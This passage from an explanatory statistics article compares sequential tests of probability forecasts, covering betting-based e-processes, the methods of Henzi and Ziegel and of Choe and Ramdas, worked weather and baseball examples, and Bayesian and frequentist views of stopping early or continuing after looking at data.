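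*On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) points out that both methods can find the truth in the long run if the significance level falls as the sample grows. It quotes Lindley's remark that 5% means different things in small and large samples. In this example, the Bayes factor's threshold rises automatically with the sample size. The Bayes factor favours a bias when z is above 2.16 after 100 days, 3.03 after 10,000 and 3.72 after a million, which correspond to p-values of 0.031, 0.0024 and 0.0002.

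### Betting on other scores

According to *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026), the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper rule for which exponentiating the score differences always gives a valid e-process. Exponentiating Brier score differences can fail to give one. On day 1, A said 0.8 and B said 0.6, so their expected Brier scores are equal if the chance of rain is 0.7. A gains 0.12 on B if it rains and loses 0.28 if it doesn't. The exponential of this difference has an expected value of 0.7 × e^0.12 + 0.3 × e^−0.28 = 1.016, so a gambler whose capital was multiplied by it would make money on average even though neither forecaster is better.

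Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, solved this problem for any proper rule and yes-or-no events. Their null hypothesis is that one forecaster, here B, has an expected penalty no higher than the rival's on every day, given everything known when the forecasts are made. Each day's factor is

1 + λ × (B's penalty − rival's penalty) / (the most that the rival could lose to B that day),

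where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chooses before the outcome. The factor can't be negative, and under the null hypothesis its expected value is at most 1. The product of the factors is therefore an e-process.

The value of λ determines how much the gambler stakes. If she believes that the chance of rain is π and chooses λ to make her capital grow as fast as possible, her factor is π/κ if it rains and (1 − π)/(1 − κ) if it doesn't, where κ is the chance of rain at which the two forecasters have equal expected scores. This is again a likelihood ratio, but she bets at the break-even odds instead of B's odds. For the Brier score, κ is the midpoint of the two forecasts, or 0.7 on day 1. For the logarithmic score, it is 0.707.

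A gambler who trusts A therefore multiplies her capital by 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 on day 1, compared with 1.33 at B's odds. After ten days she has 5.1 instead of 42.9, so the record is much stronger evidence that B's probabilities are wrong than that B scores worse than A. If she trusts C instead of A, her capital peaks at 3.3 on day 5 and ends at 0.75.

Henzi and Ziegel also considered the claim that B does at least as well as A under every proper scoring rule. The fastest-growing bet against this claim uses B's own odds. The 42.9 is therefore evidence both against B's probabilities being exactly right and against the claim that the true chance of rain never lies on A's side of B's forecast.

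#### Better on some days or better on average

Rejecting Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis shows only that B was worse than the rival on some days. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than her rival every Sunday and much worse on all other days. A powerful test will eventually reject the hypothesis that she is never better, although almost anyone would prefer the rival's forecasts.

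Choe and Ramdas therefore test the hypothesis that B's expected penalty, averaged over the days so far, is never higher than the rival's. If the penalties can differ by at most 1, as with the Brier score, their e-process is

exp(λ × (rival's lead so far) − ψ(λ) × V), where ψ(λ) = ¼(−ln(1 − 2λ) − 2λ).

Here λ is between 0 and ½, and V is the sum of the squared gaps between each day's difference and the average of the earlier differences. Unlike the Bayes factor, this measure falls when the daily differences vary more. The evaluator can fix λ in advance or average the e-process over many values of λ.

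With λ = 0.4, A's Brier lead of 1.67 over B gives V = 0.168 and an e-process of 1.9. The best λ in hindsight gives only 2.0. The next table compares three null hypotheses on the ten-day record, using 1 divided by the maximum of each e-process.

| Null hypothesis | Method | A as rival | C as rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's probability is right every day | Betting at B's odds | 0.023 | 0.059 |
| B's expected Brier score is no worse than the rival's on any day | Henzi and Ziegel | 0.20 | 0.30 |
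| B's average expected Brier score is never worse than the rival's | Choe and Ramdas | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The hypotheses become broader down the table, and a broader hypothesis is harder to reject. If B's probabilities are right, B can't have a worse expected score than A on any day, and if B is not worse on any day, it can't be worse on average. The Diebold–Mariano test also concerns average scores, yet its p-value for A against B was below 0.001. The standard error used to calculate that p-value is probably too small on this record.

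#### How much power the sequential tests lose

Henzi and Ziegel simulated 600 independent pairs of forecasts and set the probability of the event halfway between the two forecasts in each pair, so that neither forecaster was better. A t-test at the 5% level that also allowed stopping after 150, 300 or 450 forecasts rejected the true null hypothesis 12% of the time. The e-process kept its error rate below 5%, but when one forecaster really was better, it detected the difference less often than a t-test with a fixed sample size. This gap in detection rates was larger for forecasts made two or three steps ahead.

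They then compared rain forecasts for four European airports, using about ten years of data and fitting the methods on half of it. The methods were isotonic regression and two versions of logistic regression, of which only the full version used the spread of the weather model's runs. The table lists the better method first, and the p-values are from Diebold–Mariano tests.

| Forecasts | Methods compared | Mean Brier scores | E-value | p-value |
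|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels, 1 day ahead | Isotonic, simple logistic | 0.107, 0.118 | over 100 | below 0.0001 |
| Brussels, 3 days ahead | Isotonic, simple logistic | 0.134, 0.136 | over 100 | 0.19 |
| London, 3 days ahead | Isotonic, simple logistic | 0.152, 0.155 | 40.9 | 0.14 |
| Brussels, 5 days ahead | Full logistic, simple logistic | 0.161, 0.164 | 3.4 | 0.0003 |

Henzi and Ziegel conclude that the two approaches mostly agree, and the first row is typical of the clear cases. The other rows show how they can differ. In the second and third, the e-value is strong evidence that the simple regression was worse on some days, while the p-value gives little reason to think it was worse on average. In the last row, the e-value has lost power because forecasts five days ahead overlap, so the method multiplies factors only for forecasts five days apart and averages the five products.

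Choe and Ramdas reanalysed the one-day forecasts with their broader null hypothesis. For Frankfurt, they found strong evidence that isotonic regression had beaten the simple logistic regression at some point, but not that it was better on average.

They also compared forecasts of 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Probabilities derived from betting odds had a better Brier score than those of the website FiveThirtyEight. The 95% interval for the average difference ran from 0.0006 to 0.0027, and the e-process reached 2,979. This interval belongs to a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average difference, so a reader could have checked it after every game. The difference is tiny, and a shorter record might not have revealed it.

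#### Extensions

*Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison to many forecasters. At any time, its method gives a set that contains the best forecasters with a chosen probability. E-values can also test a single forecaster's calibration. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) reports that, in simulations, its e-values had power competitive with tests for a fixed sample size.

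Forecasts made several steps ahead remain difficult to test because some bets are still open when the evaluator wants to stop. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes how to handle this by making the stopping rule stricter or by shrinking each e-value to allow for the worst result of the open bets. Both methods make it harder to reject a bad forecaster.

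In some fields the null hypothesis is a computer simulation with no formula for its probabilities. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) uses simulated outcomes in place of a formula. As with a Bayes factor, the gambler does best by forecasting each outcome as well as possible from the earlier ones.

### Stopping early

A Bayesian evaluator may stop collecting outcomes whenever she likes. Her posterior odds depend on the prior odds and the probabilities the forecasters gave to the outcomes, and her reason for stopping changes neither. Suppose that either A or B is right, with equal prior probability, and that she stops when the Bayes factor for A reaches 20. Over many such records, A will be right in at least 20 of every 21 in which she stops.

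Frequentists object to stopping early because an ordinary p-value then no longer controls the error rate, which was 12% in Henzi and Ziegel's simulation. With no limit on the length of the record, someone who checks z every day is certain to see it pass 1.96 eventually, even if the null hypothesis is true.

A Bayesian can reply that this is a fault of the fixed threshold. In the temperature example, an evaluator could keep collecting data until z reached 2.5, but if that took more than about 510 days, the Bayes factor would still favour the fixed forecaster. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the Bayes factor against a correct fixed forecaster ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. So when the null hypothesis specifies every probability, a Bayesian can stop at any time and still have a frequentist bound on the chance of wrongly rejecting it.

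The guarantee can fail if the null hypothesis has an unknown parameter. Suppose that, under the null hypothesis, every day has the same unknown chance of rain, with a uniform prior, and that the true chance is 0.6. Although the null hypothesis is true, the learning model's extra loss from having to estimate the chance accumulates. The Bayes factor for B over the learning model therefore reaches 26 after 1,000 days if 60% of them are wet, and it keeps growing. Polson and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds on average over the prior, not for each value of the parameter. A Bayesian would answer that B also assumes a constant chance of rain, so this Bayes factor supports the value 0.6 and is no evidence against constancy.

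To get a guarantee that holds for every constant chance, we can let A bet against each constant forecaster separately and record the smallest capital, which is the capital won from the constant forecaster who did best in hindsight. In the ten-day record that forecaster is B, so the evidence against the constant forecasters as a group is also 42.9. The Bayes factor for A over the learning model is larger, at 118, but its guarantee holds only on average over the prior.

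A frequentist and a Bayesian who use the same measure of evidence may still stop at different thresholds. A frequentist who accepts a 5% chance of a false rejection stops when the evidence reaches 20. Polson and colleagues give the Bayesian's threshold as the prior odds on the null hypothesis times the loss from a false rejection, divided by the loss from a missed one. If the prior odds are even and a false rejection brings five times the loss of a missed one, the Bayesian stops at 5. With the same loss ratio but prior odds of 9 to 1 on the null hypothesis, the threshold is 45.

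Allowing a test to stop at any time can require more observations, depending on the problem. Polson and colleagues simulated 200,000 records of a yes-or-no event with a true probability of 0.65. The rival forecast was 0.65, and the null hypothesis was 0.5. The likelihood ratio took 68 observations on average to reach 20, with a standard deviation of 53. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 67 observations for an 80% chance of rejection. The sequential test is about as fast on average, although an unlucky evaluator may wait much longer. This comparison favours betting because the rival was exactly right. If the rival is further from the truth than the null hypothesis, the capital tends to shrink, and the test may never reject a false null hypothesis.

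Statisticians have other ways to stop a test early. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that the likelihood-ratio test is Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s without a lower limit for accepting the null hypothesis. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) keeps an ordinary test with a planned sample size and tracks a prediction of its result. This method avoids betting, but the evaluator must still choose a maximum sample size.

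#### Continuing after a look at the data

Evaluators often decide to collect more data because the first results look promising. Shafer (2023), in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, distinguishes this practice, called optional continuation, from following a stopping rule chosen in advance. The problem with basing the amount of data on the results became known through Joseph Rhine's experiments on extra-sensory perception, in which his laboratory stopped testing each subject once the success rate looked significant, then combined the results.

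Shafer argues that a gambler may keep betting without having planned to, as long as she never risks more than her original stake. If an evaluator sees C's capital of 6.5 after ten days and decides to continue for another ten, the gambler bets with the 6.5 and may lose it. She can't put in another £1 to make up for losses. A Bayesian does the same calculation when she uses the posterior odds from the first ten days as the prior odds for the next ten.

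Neither method allows the evaluator to choose the rival after seeing the outcomes. In an example from Polson and colleagues, two gamblers each start with a capital of 1, and one bets everything on heads while the other bets everything on tails. After one toss of a fair coin, the larger of their two capitals is always 2. Averaging the capitals, rather than picking the larger, is valid. If the evaluator had decided beforehand to split £1 equally between A's and C's forecasts, her capital would be 24.7 after ten days. This is also the Bayes factor against B when A and C have equal prior weight.
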